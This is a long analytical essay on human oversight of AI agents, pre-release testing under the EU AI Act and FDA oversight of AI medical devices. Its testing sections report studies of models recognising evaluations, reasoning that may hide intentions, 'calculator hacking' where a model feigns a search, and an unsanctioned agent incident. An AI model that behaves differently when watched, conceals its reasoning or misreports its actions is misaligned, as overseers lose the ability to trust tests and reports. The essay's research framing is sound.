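The evidence is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue, since testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim about lasting loss of skill on developers' own accounts, studies of other automated systems and early research on the brain activity of people who write essays with AI. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis.

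They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise partway through a longer plan. This difference explains why adapting to agents is harder, but it does not show that people cannot do it. The experienced Claude Code users who approve less and interrupt more may be adapting already.

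### Stop buttons and rollback

An alert overseer still needs to know when to press the stop button. A boiler operator watches for the pressure to pass a red line, and someone has to define the equivalent for an agent in advance, such as a payment above €200 or a deletion outside the project folder. The stop button works best against failures that somebody thought to define, so it depends on the foreseeability assumption as well. Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, goes back to asking for approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A harmful action that the check mistakes for a safe one does not count towards either limit.

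Speed matters too, because a fast agent may have sent a hundred wrong rejections before even an attentive recruiter can react.

Article 14 requires the system to halt "in a safe state". This is simple for a boiler, which cools once the burner is off. But an agent that stops while moving personnel records between two databases may leave half of them in each, and one that stops while defending a network may leave it exposed. The provider has to know where in a task the system can safely stop, and for an open-ended task the provider may not know all of those points.

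Rollback, which means restoring an earlier version, requires a copy from before the error. If a company keeps backups for 14 days and takes 19 days to notice that an agent is corrupting payroll records, every backup contains the error. Even if a clean copy exists, restoring it erases the correct entries made since. If the agent has emailed someone's medical history to the whole office, restoring a backup can't undo the disclosure. A person can safely review reversible work afterwards, but has to check irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

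### Conditions in which people catch errors

People are most useful when they have information the system lacks. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a tool that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. An evaluation that Green cites as a contrary case found that workers overrode many of the tool's mistaken scores. They could use what callers had told them about the family, which the score did not include.

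In experiments that Green cites, people also made better decisions with an algorithm when they first recorded a preliminary decision of their own. A recruiter, for example, could grade a CV before seeing the tool's score, so that the score doesn't become the starting point. This takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues report early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

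Employers can change time and workload more easily than any other condition. The decline in the Anthropic experiment is a reason to limit long sessions, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks and rotation between tasks. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output, so that people who miss them can rest or be retrained. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and an employer could misuse it to judge staff performance.

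Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. If each reviewer independently missed 86.4 percent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, both would miss

$$0.864^2 \approx 0.75,$$

or three errors in four. Two careful reviewers who each missed 10 percent would together miss only 1 percent, but only if their mistakes were unrelated.

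Overseers need authority they can use in practice. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were free to reject any recommendation, yet in interviews they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Mitchell and colleagues suggest separating the overseer from anyone who benefits when the AI's output is accepted, and removing targets that reward volume. A recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly, for example, has a reason not to reject the AI's recommendations.

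### Supervising a system instead of each action

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews with developers that identified four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. Approving commands one by one, which the evidence suggests people do badly, is only a small part of oversight.

People who oversee AI agents seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. Some of those rejections will be about taste, and the agent may not follow even a good plan. But a plan shows how the steps fit together, which a single command cannot. When the work is reversible, a person can also review a whole batch of changes after the agent has made them.

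Standing rules further reduce the number of decisions. A user might allow an agent to read any calendar but forbid it to send personnel files outside the company. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation.

Some harms are visible only across many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75 percent of the men's, but selecting one more woman would remove the difference. With the same rates among 1,000 women and 1,000 men, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A recruiter who approves each choice separately could find every one reasonable and never see the pattern.

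EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the Joint Research Centre's work, therefore recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. Article 26 requires an employer to monitor a high-risk tool on the basis of the provider's instructions, so whether anyone calculates these selection rates may depend on whether the provider asked for them.

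## Experiments on pre-release tests

An employer that calculates selection rates over a thousand applicants may discover that its ranking tool disadvantages women, but by then the tool has ranked all of those applicants. The AI Act expects the provider to catch most such faults earlier, by testing the tool before selling it. These tests protect applicants only if the prior-assessment assumption holds, meaning that test results predict how the system behaves in use.

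### What a test needs

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain why regulators came to rely on testing. The developer of a single-task system trains it on some examples with known outcomes and tests it on the rest. If recruiters have graded 10,000 past applications, the developer of a ranking tool can train it on 8,000 and compare its grades for the other 2,000 with the recruiters' grades. Such a test has a clear target, a bounded scope and reproducible results, but Wang and colleagues argue that all three weaken when a model has no particular task.

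| What a test needs | CV-ranking tool | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear target | Agreement with recruiters' grades | A broad ability or property, such as reasoning or bias |
| Bounded scope | CVs and job advertisements | Almost any request |
| Reproducible results | Same applications, same accuracy | Behaviour varies with instructions, tools and further training |

Developers train language models mainly to predict missing or upcoming words, but customers buy them for other tasks. Evaluators therefore test general abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. Wang and colleagues consider the link between these scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". A second evaluator can repeat the benchmark on the original model and get a similar score, but a firm that has since trained the model further on its own files is using a different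 model.

Wang and colleagues conclude that evaluating a model alone cannot show what harm it will do, and they criticise SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, for requiring such an evaluation. This goes a little too far for some dangers, because the setting matters less to whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent than to whether it ranks applicants fairly. They allow for this by accepting rules based on a model's technical properties where a risk is severe and rules about uses are impractical.

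### Benchmarks that measure something else

A benchmark meant to measure bias or reasoning may test something else. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

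Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Suppose one model scores 82 percent on 500 questions and another scores 80 percent. If the two results are independent samples, the margin of error on the difference is about five points, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

The choice of questions can also mislead. An exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to multiply, so a good score on it is weak evidence of skill at harder arithmetic. Models also do markedly worse on newly written questions that resemble those in GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Bean and colleagues think this is probably because the original questions were in the training data. Their review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies never submitted to a conference, which may be better or worse.

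Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models to check the benchmarks against each other. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models in roughly the same order. The researchers compared the rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Benchmarks that shared a safety label often agreed only weakly, and many correlations for bias, refusal of harmful requests and detection of unsafe content were close to zero or negative.

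BBQ, a bias benchmark, contains questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.15 higher (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers of commercial models often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias score, so a new version of a model could appear fairer because it is better at reading the question.

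The scoring method also mattered. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format (such as multiple choice) predicted agreement better than sharing a subject.

Weak agreement among bias tests does not prove that they are bad, because "bias" may cover several unrelated faults. Some benchmarks also measured what their names suggest. OR-Bench, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests, was clearly distinct from tests of general ability. It also measures a drawback that other safety scores miss, since models that refused harmful requests more often tended to refuse harmless ones more often too.

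### How much effort a test allows

Even a well-designed test may give a low score because the evaluator stopped it early. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may process in one attempt, to save money and keep results comparable. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular reported that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual in tests of hacking ability. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 percent of the institute's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

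Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. If $s_0$ is the success rate at budget $B_0$ and $b$ the gain per doubling, the rate at budget $B$ is about

$$s(B) = s_0 + b \log_2 \frac{B}{B_0}.$$

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points each time the token budget doubles. At that rate, the model would succeed 17.5 percent of the time with 10 million tokens. A developer with a danger threshold of 20 percent would therefore release the model if it tested with 10 million tokens, but hold it back if it tested with 50 million.

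An attempt under the 50 million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which many attackers could afford. An evaluator needs many tasks and repeats, but 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost only about $10,000.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much more inference compute than usual on five benchmarks outside security.

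| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
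| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software benchmarks already had large budgets, so the researchers could not raise them by much, and TerminalBench scores were still rising at the new limit. HealthBench is better evidence that effort sometimes makes little difference, because its budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

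The scoring was also generous, since a model could submit up to 999 answers and, on most benchmarks, needed only one correct answer to succeed. This is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see when a break-in has worked, but a patient who received several different answers from a chatbot would not know which to believe. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each one was right, and 9 points when it did not.

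Newer models usually gained more from large budgets, so tests with a fixed budget may understate progress by more each year. A test result can also go out of date before a new model appears. AISI found that a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. So the thresholds Article 9 requires mean little for an ability like hacking unless the provider also states the test budget and model version.

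### Models that recognise tests

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. Language models can often detect tests too, even though nobody programmed them to.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in 2025, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. A follow-up by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a set of 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. They scored the answers with a measure called AUROC:

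$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{a random test record looks more test-like than a random real one}).$$

The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

Because the researchers asked the models directly, these scores measure what models can detect when prompted. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly. The scores also depended partly on the source of the conversations. Among real conversations, differences in which model had written them explained about 11 percent of the variation in how test-like they seemed.

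Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI also studied whether a model recognizes tests, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. When asked, GPT-5.2 correctly identified at least 98.9 percent of records from each group of conventional tests, and it mistook 5.4 percent of real conversations for tests. In 27 percent of tests designed to tempt it into scheming, it mentioned unprompted in its written reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 0.018 percent of cases in real use.

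A model's recognition that it is being tested can change its behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to this recognition and safety-related behaviour shifted. How much recognition distorts an ordinary safety score is still unknown. The score could be too high if the model behaves well because it expects to be graded, or too low if it behaves badly because it has worked out that nothing in the test is real.

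### The same agent in another office

Anthropic's vending-machine trials suggest that good results in one setting may not carry over to another that looks similar. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that in the first trial, Anthropic's model Claude ran a small vending machine in the company's office for about a month and lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. It also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

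Anthropic repeated the trial months later with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, and the business did much better in the company's own offices. The same system then ran a machine at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*. There it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. (The newspaper's headline put the loss at "hundreds of dollars".)

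These were single trials without controls, so they can't show why the results differed. The journalists may have tried harder to trick the agent. If a provider had stated the intended purpose as "running an office vending machine", that description would have covered both sites, and the provider's test report from the first site would have been accurate. The provider of a CV-ranking tool can at least compare a new employer's CVs with those in its test sample, but it is much harder to measure in advance how a new group of people will bargain with an agent.

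### When written reasoning stops being informative

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read it for signs of cheating or deception. This can reveal faults that don't show in the answer, but only if the model writes down what it is doing.

A model's written reasoning can be incomplete. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified every record from Williams and colleagues' tests for cheating as a test, but its reasoning during those tests mentioned being tested in only 1.2 percent of cases. It may not have considered whether it was being tested, or it may have left the thought out of its reasoning. Li and colleagues treat the rate of such mentions as a lower bound on how often a model recognises a test.

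Training could make the reasoning even less informative. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning admits to a shortcut, the model may learn to take fewer shortcuts or only to stop mentioning them. An evaluator who read only the reasoning could not tell which had happened. This problem can affect even realistic tests. Williams and colleagues, for instance, use automated graders that read a model's full reasoning to find deception and similar misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it may miss some misbehaviour if future models reason less legibly, omit key steps or learn to hide their intentions.

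### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI's method answers several of these objections. The researchers take real conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and delete the model's last reply. The new model writes a replacement, and automated graders count how often the new model misbehaves. The researchers use that rate to forecast how often it will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the same graders examine its real conversations, so anyone with the data can check how accurate the forecast was.

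Williams and colleagues applied this method to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed these forecasts before looking at the rates in actual use, although they had changed the method after the model's release. OpenAI reports that the median error across releases was a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

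The researchers compared the forecasts with OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, and with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

| Comparison | Result for the simulation |
|---|---|
| Direction of change, where a rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Right in 12 of 13 cases (existing test: 7 of 13) |
| Rates for GPT-5.4, against the existing test | Closer for 6 of 9 behaviours |
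| Rates for GPT-5.4, against assuming no change | Closer for 11 of 20 behaviours |
| The same, where a rate changed at least 1.5-fold | Closer for 8 of 11 behaviours |

The simulation is clearly better than the existing test at predicting whether a problem will grow or shrink. The researchers also preregistered the hypothesis that it would beat a forecast of no change, but the overall results did not support this. A no-change forecast works well as long as rates stay stable. The simulation did better when rates changed a lot. Regulators care most about those cases, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

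The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to technical differences between the simulation and the live product. They calculate that if the simulation had matched the product exactly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

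GPT-5.2 could also barely tell the simulated conversations from real ones. It classified 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real conversations.

Rare failures remain out of reach. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only a

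$$1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 10\%$$

chance of containing it even once. As with the 3/n rule, a service with a billion conversations a day would still produce about a hundred such failures daily.

The forecasts also cover only part of what people do with the models. Most of the study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and other firms' products built on the models, where an employer would be most likely to rank CVs. The same graders work before and after release, so a harm they overlook is missing from both the forecast and the check. Rates also drifted while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next, so an accurate forecast may become wrong within weeks. OpenAI's adjustments to its instructions for the model may explain some of this drift.

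Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other software. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, and AISI has published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during one of its cyber tests. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the software's responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then asked another model to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. Once the imitator could draw on the original session, the code and records of earlier responses, that rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

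When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 with itself, rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones. This is good evidence that the simulator works, but weaker evidence that it can forecast the behaviour of a new agent, which may take paths that no earlier session recorded.

### Releasing in stages

A provider can also release a system to a small group first and watch what happens. If a chatbot handles a billion messages a day, one percent of its users send about ten million. A failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages would appear about 50 times on the first day. A staged release also tests the system on people the developer didn't choose. For example, Anthropic would have learned a good deal about its vending machine by trying it in one more office.

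Trying a system on a small group before releasing it widely works only if someone notices the failures and the first users resemble the later ones. Volunteers who sign up early are often more skilled and forgiving than the public. The first group also bears the risk, which is acceptable when the harm is bad restaurant advice but much less so when it is a rejected job application.

Staged release provides evidence from use, which weakens the case for relying on checks made in advance. Under the AI Act, however, supplying a high-risk system to even the first customer generally counts as placing it on the market. The conformity assessment therefore comes before the first stage and can't use evidence from it.

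### What outside evaluators can add

Developers benefit when their models test well, so outside evaluators could make the tests more credible. The main difficulty for outside evaluators is getting evidence, since real conversations are private and, as OpenAI acknowledges, the most informative evidence is often available only to the company that built the model.

Public data can partly substitute for private data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts using recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave more in about 64 percent of comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time. An outsider could use public conversations to find a large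 problem, but could not reliably confirm a small difference.

Some developers show outsiders confidential material instead. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the model posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development.

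In October 2026 METR published a review of a later claim by Anthropic that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

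Outside reviewers also need to know whether a company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A finding of low risk is reassuring only if someone has shown that the methods can do this. If a company considers a model safe mainly because its abilities are limited, it has to check that conclusion again for each more capable model.

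## The record of AI in medical devices

Medical regulators have made such checks on AI for three decades, both when a product is new and when its maker changes it. No other field has approved AI by its intended use for so long. The earliest entry on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) public list of AI-enabled medical devices dates from 1995. By 2026 the FDA had cleared 1,357 of these devices, 78 percent of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

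### Clearance for a stated use

Software can be a medical device, under the definition in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The maker usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it for that use and can seek it through three main routes. In the most common, called 510(k), the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and the maker has to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on equivalence to an existing one. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

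Nearly all AI devices authorized by the FDA went through the 510(k) pathway, which does not require prospective testing on people. A device may therefore have been cleared because it was substantially equivalent to an older product that was not tested on patients either.

A device's stated use also affects how risky it appears. FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, used an international scheme with four categories. For a patient in a critical condition, software falls into category II if it informs a doctor's decision, III if it drives the decision and IV if it makes the diagnosis. The same program could move up two categories because its maker rewrote the stated use. This causes few problems when a program can only read mammograms.

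### Why algorithms had to stay fixed

Until 2019, the FDA typically cleared only "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning after its release, so it might classify a scan as clear in March and the same scan as suspicious in June. The evidence that the FDA reviewed would cover only the March version, whichever answer is right.

Makers also had a practical reason to lock their algorithms. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission, so a program that retrained itself every night might need a new clearance each time.

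Locking a program keeps it the same, but later cases may stop resembling the ones it was tested on. As hospitals buy new scanners and treat new groups of patients, a locked program can slowly become less accurate.

### Agreeing changes in advance

In December 2022 Congress gave makers a way to improve a device without a new FDA submission for each change. The maker describes future changes in a predetermined change control plan, included in its original application, and can carry them out later if the FDA authorises the plan. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025.

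A plan has three parts: a description of each change, the method for developing and testing it, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The changes must stay within the device's intended use. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) stresses that the maker must follow the plan exactly, because a deviation can make the device unlawful to sell.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care program that monitors signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. The FDA leaves the figures blank, but suppose the original program detects 90 percent of emergencies and the plan allows that rate to fall by at most 2 percentage points.

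The maker retrains the program and tests it on patients who were not in the training data. False alarms fall by a third. Detection falls by 0.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 0.6. Even the largest plausible loss is within the limit, so the maker can release the update after revising the labelling and telling users. If the interval had reached a loss of 2.5 points, the update would have failed, even with the same best estimate.

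In another version of the example, the retrained program turns out to predict instability before it begins. This is a medical improvement, but the maker must file a new submission before advertising it because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

Fibresolve, a program that checks chest scans for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has actually been through the process. Its first version used only the scan, while the second adds age, sex and a breathing measurement. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the program identifies, rose from 41.0 to 44.6 percent. Specificity, the share of patients without it whom the program correctly clears, rose from 86.6 to 88.0 percent.

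The plan required evidence that neither figure had fallen by more than 10 points, and the new version passed easily. But 10 points is a large drop to allow when sensitivity starts at 41 percent. The maker's own staff did most of the work on the study, which reused the patients from the first version's main trial. Reusing them allows a fair comparison of the two versions but provides little evidence of how the new one will perform in other hospitals.

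Change control plans let an algorithm change, but only in ways its maker can describe beforehand, so they depend on a form of the foreseeability assumption. They are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 AI devices from 2024, of which 28 had a plan.

The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defined in its first conformity assessment, but according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, it does not specify how detailed the definition must be. The European Commission proposed adding change control plans to EU device law in December 2025. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) welcome the idea but point out that it does not fit systems that learn continuously or agents that consult changing databases. Such plans would also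 suit general-purpose models badly, since developers often discover what a new version can do only after training it.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people can properly test medical AI before relying on it widely comes from a breast cancer screening trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022.

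AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes a study that compared mammogram screening with and without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a commercial program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

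The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a screening that did not detect them and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include cancers the radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that were not yet visible.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
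| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates are from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also gives a 44.2 percent reduction in radiologists' reading work. Sensitivity follows from the first two rows. For the AI group it is

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} \approx 0.805.$$

The interval-cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI screening would count as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent. AI screening met that standard, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was statistically significantly higher with AI, and the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89).

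Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have made the woman ill. A clear fall in interval cancers would have been good evidence that the extra detections mattered, but the trial was too small to show whether they fell. The results also do not show whether fewer women died.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women screened in routine practice. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while about the same share of women in each group had to return for further tests. The study did not assign women to the groups at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap in detection.

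Several features of screening made this assessment possible. The program had one task, and the trial took place within the national programme, so its participants resembled the women who would later use the service. Most missed cancers were found within a couple of years, so the researchers could count errors that nobody had noticed at the time. A mistake by the program was also unlikely to be decisive, because a woman with a wrongly low score still had her images read by one radiologist instead of two.

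Even so, the final results came almost five years after the first woman joined the trial. They apply to one version of the software, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The program was already on sale, so the trial could inform hospitals deciding whether to adopt it, but not the regulators' original decision to allow its sale.

### The Epic sepsis model

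Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to American hospitals, built a model to warn staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although the FDA had not reviewed it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5, which was substantially worse than Epic had reported.

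*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that, in earlier research, the model detected 33 percent of sepsis cases at the usual alert threshold, and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. At those rates, in 1,000 hospital stays with 70 cases of sepsis, the model would detect 23 cases, miss 47, and raise about 170 false alarms.

Much of the disagreement with Epic was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considered its definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes, imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A hospital bill can record that a patient had sepsis without showing when it began, and an early warning is useful only if it comes before doctors know.

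The FDA never reviewed Epic's product, so this failure is not evidence against FDA review. It is better evidence about developers assessing their own products, as most providers of Annex III systems will do under the EU AI Act. Epic's test was accurate by its own definition, so an auditor who only repeated it would have missed the problem.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and reports an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a large improvement, but most alerts were still false. Results also varied so much between institutions that the researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

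### How soon recalls come

Recalls are one measure of the problems that went undetected before clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3 percent). Makers began 43 percent of these recalls within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Most of the recalls (109) concerned diagnostic or measurement errors.

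The share of recalls that came early partly reflects how recent many AI devices are. A device that the FDA cleared in 2023 could not have had a recall in its third year by November 2024, when the study ended.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled, with a median delay of 458 days. The recall rate was 7.8 percent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 percent for devices with one, but the link was much less certain after adjustment for other factors. Problems with how people used a device were more strongly associated with recalls, though that estimate also had a wide margin of error.

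Some of these recalls may have had nothing to do with AI, because a faulty cable in an AI-enabled scanner counts as an AI device recall. In Ren and colleagues' data, 12.1 percent of products that combined software with hardware had a recall, compared with 2.1 percent of standalone software.

Recalls are uncommon, and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found them rarer for AI devices than for other devices cleared through 510(k). The low rate is reassuring only if someone would notice when a device went wrong.

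### What adverse-event reports leave out

American makers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023, in a dataset of 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports.

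These two products are not necessarily the most dangerous, because the FDA's database does not record how often people use each device. Ten reports from a million uses look the same as ten from a thousand. The two makers may also be more careful about reporting. Both deaths in the data involved users of the glucose monitor, but the reports did not indicate that the device was responsible.

Many reports also lack basic facts. None gave the location of the event, 73 percent did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional (compared with 43 percent for medical devices in general), and 32 percent had no date (compared with 22 percent).

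The main gap in reporting is that some faults appear only across many patients, and better forms would not fix it. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80 percent chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. The program is badly wrong, but no single case can show this, because one in five patients with that score would be healthy even if the score were accurate. Nor can a single case show that a program makes more errors for one ethnic group or becomes less accurate as the patients change. None of these faults counts as a reportable event, and neither does a tool being so unhelpful that doctors ignore it.

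Babic and colleagues suggest that device makers send the FDA quarterly reports on performance and on changes in training data or conditions of use. A hiring tool would need similar reporting.

### Chatbots at the edge of device law

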